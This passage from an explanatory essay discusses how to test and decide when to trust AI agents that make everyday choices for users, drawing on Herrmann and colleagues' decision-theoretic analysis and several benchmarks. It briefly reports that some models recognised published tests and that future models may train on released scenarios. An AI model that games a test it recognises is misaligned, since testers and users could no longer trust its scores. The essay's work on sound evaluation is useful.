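Fish and colleagues measure how models behave, without prescribing how they should. An effort version of their test would mainly need to add users, because a model that always values an hour at €1 could score perfectly for reliability and competency while making bad choices for a user who values it at €12. The test should therefore give the model information about real people, compare the value it puts on an hour for each person with the value that person puts on it, and report the loss in euros.

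### Why a good score may not last

Even when users make real choices, the test is usually hypothetical for the agent, because its answer doesn't make anyone wait. One solution is to run the agent alongside users who are receiving real offers, let it prepare its response, and have ordinary software block the final step. The tester can then compare the agent's response with what the user did.

Models may also recognise a published test, as some did in Cook and colleagues' economic games. Pochampally has released all 156 scenarios with the annotators' labels, so others can check the results, but future models may train on the data. Changing the numbers in a scenario helps a little, but using new situations helps more, particularly if the tester keeps some of them private.

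A series of single questions can also be a poor substitute for a long task. In *DelegationBench*, each model was more likely to carry out an action if it had approved of similar actions when judging, but the models that approved most often weren't the ones that acted most often. A company that picked a model by its answers to questions could easily pick the wrong one. Tests that spell out the rule can also mislead. The three models that Pochampally tested with explicit written policies followed them with 97% to 100% accuracy, but that is weak evidence of how they would handle a user who had only written "I don't mind waiting a bit".

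Finally, the model may change. Google retired Gemini 1.5 Pro before Fish and colleagues could run the competency part of the patience test on it. Testers should report the exact model version, its settings and the date with each result, and the company should repeat the test after every update. Private offers also help here, because the new version can't have been trained on them.

### When imperfect alignment is good enough

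Every agent will make some mistakes on such a test, so the user still has to decide whether to use the agent. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025), that decision depends on how well the agent's values match the user's, how accurate its beliefs are, and which options it can reach that the user can't.

A user can trust an agent with every possible decision or only with a particular kind. Trusting it with every decision requires near-perfect alignment. Under certain assumptions, a user who learned exactly what the agent believed and valued would have to agree with its ranking of any two options. If the user and agent disagreed about even one pair, someone could construct a decision that the user would rather make than delegate.

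For a particular kind of decision, the user needs only to expect a better result on average. If the agent and the user would face the same offers, the user can compare their expected losses:

expected loss = sum over all offers of (chance of the offer × chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake)

This is the utility loss from the earlier example, weighted by how often each offer comes up.

In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225. The average is −$12.50, so on her own she leaves it closed and gets nothing. Bob can rule out one of the wrong amounts before deciding, but he cares less than Alice does about the difference between a large loss and a small one. The outcomes in the paper give Alice an average gain of $22.92 if Bob decides for her, and $29.17 if he has the same information but shares her preferences.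 His misalignment therefore loses her $6.25 on average, much less than she gains from his information.

Herrmann and colleagues then have Alice pay Bob $50 and conclude that she should still delegate, but their own table of outcomes doesn't support this. She loses about $2 on average if she pays only when Bob opens the box, as the table assumes, and about $27 if she pays every time. Their scoring method adds avoided losses and subtracts missed gains, so its results aren't amounts of money. The general argument still holds, but in this example Bob is worth hiring only for a flat fee below $22.92.

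Access to more options can also make up for an agent's misalignment. In another example, Alice and Bob have identical preferences and beliefs, but Alice can open three boxes and Bob can open five. The average result rises from 0.67 to 1.90 if Bob decides, because the two extra boxes are good. Similarly, an assistant that checks 30 refund offers may get a better result for its user than the user would get by checking three, even if it slightly misjudges how much effort a refund is worth to them. Access to more options can also do harm if they include a five-hour wait that the user would never have come across.

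The same reasoning applies to the two agents in the table. If the user needs a minute to decide on each offer, ten decisions take ten minutes, worth about €1.67 at €10 an hour. Agent A's mistakes lose only €1, so the user does slightly better by leaving all ten decisions to A. Agent B's mistakes lose far more than the user's time is worth. But B made no mistakes on waits of up to two hours, so if further tests confirmed this, the user could let B decide on those offers and have ordinary software block any longer waits.

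Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could also learn when to delegate by trial and error, provided the stakes are low and the decision comes up often. That would work for €4 refunds, but not for a decision like whether to accept a new job with longer hours, which the user may face only once.
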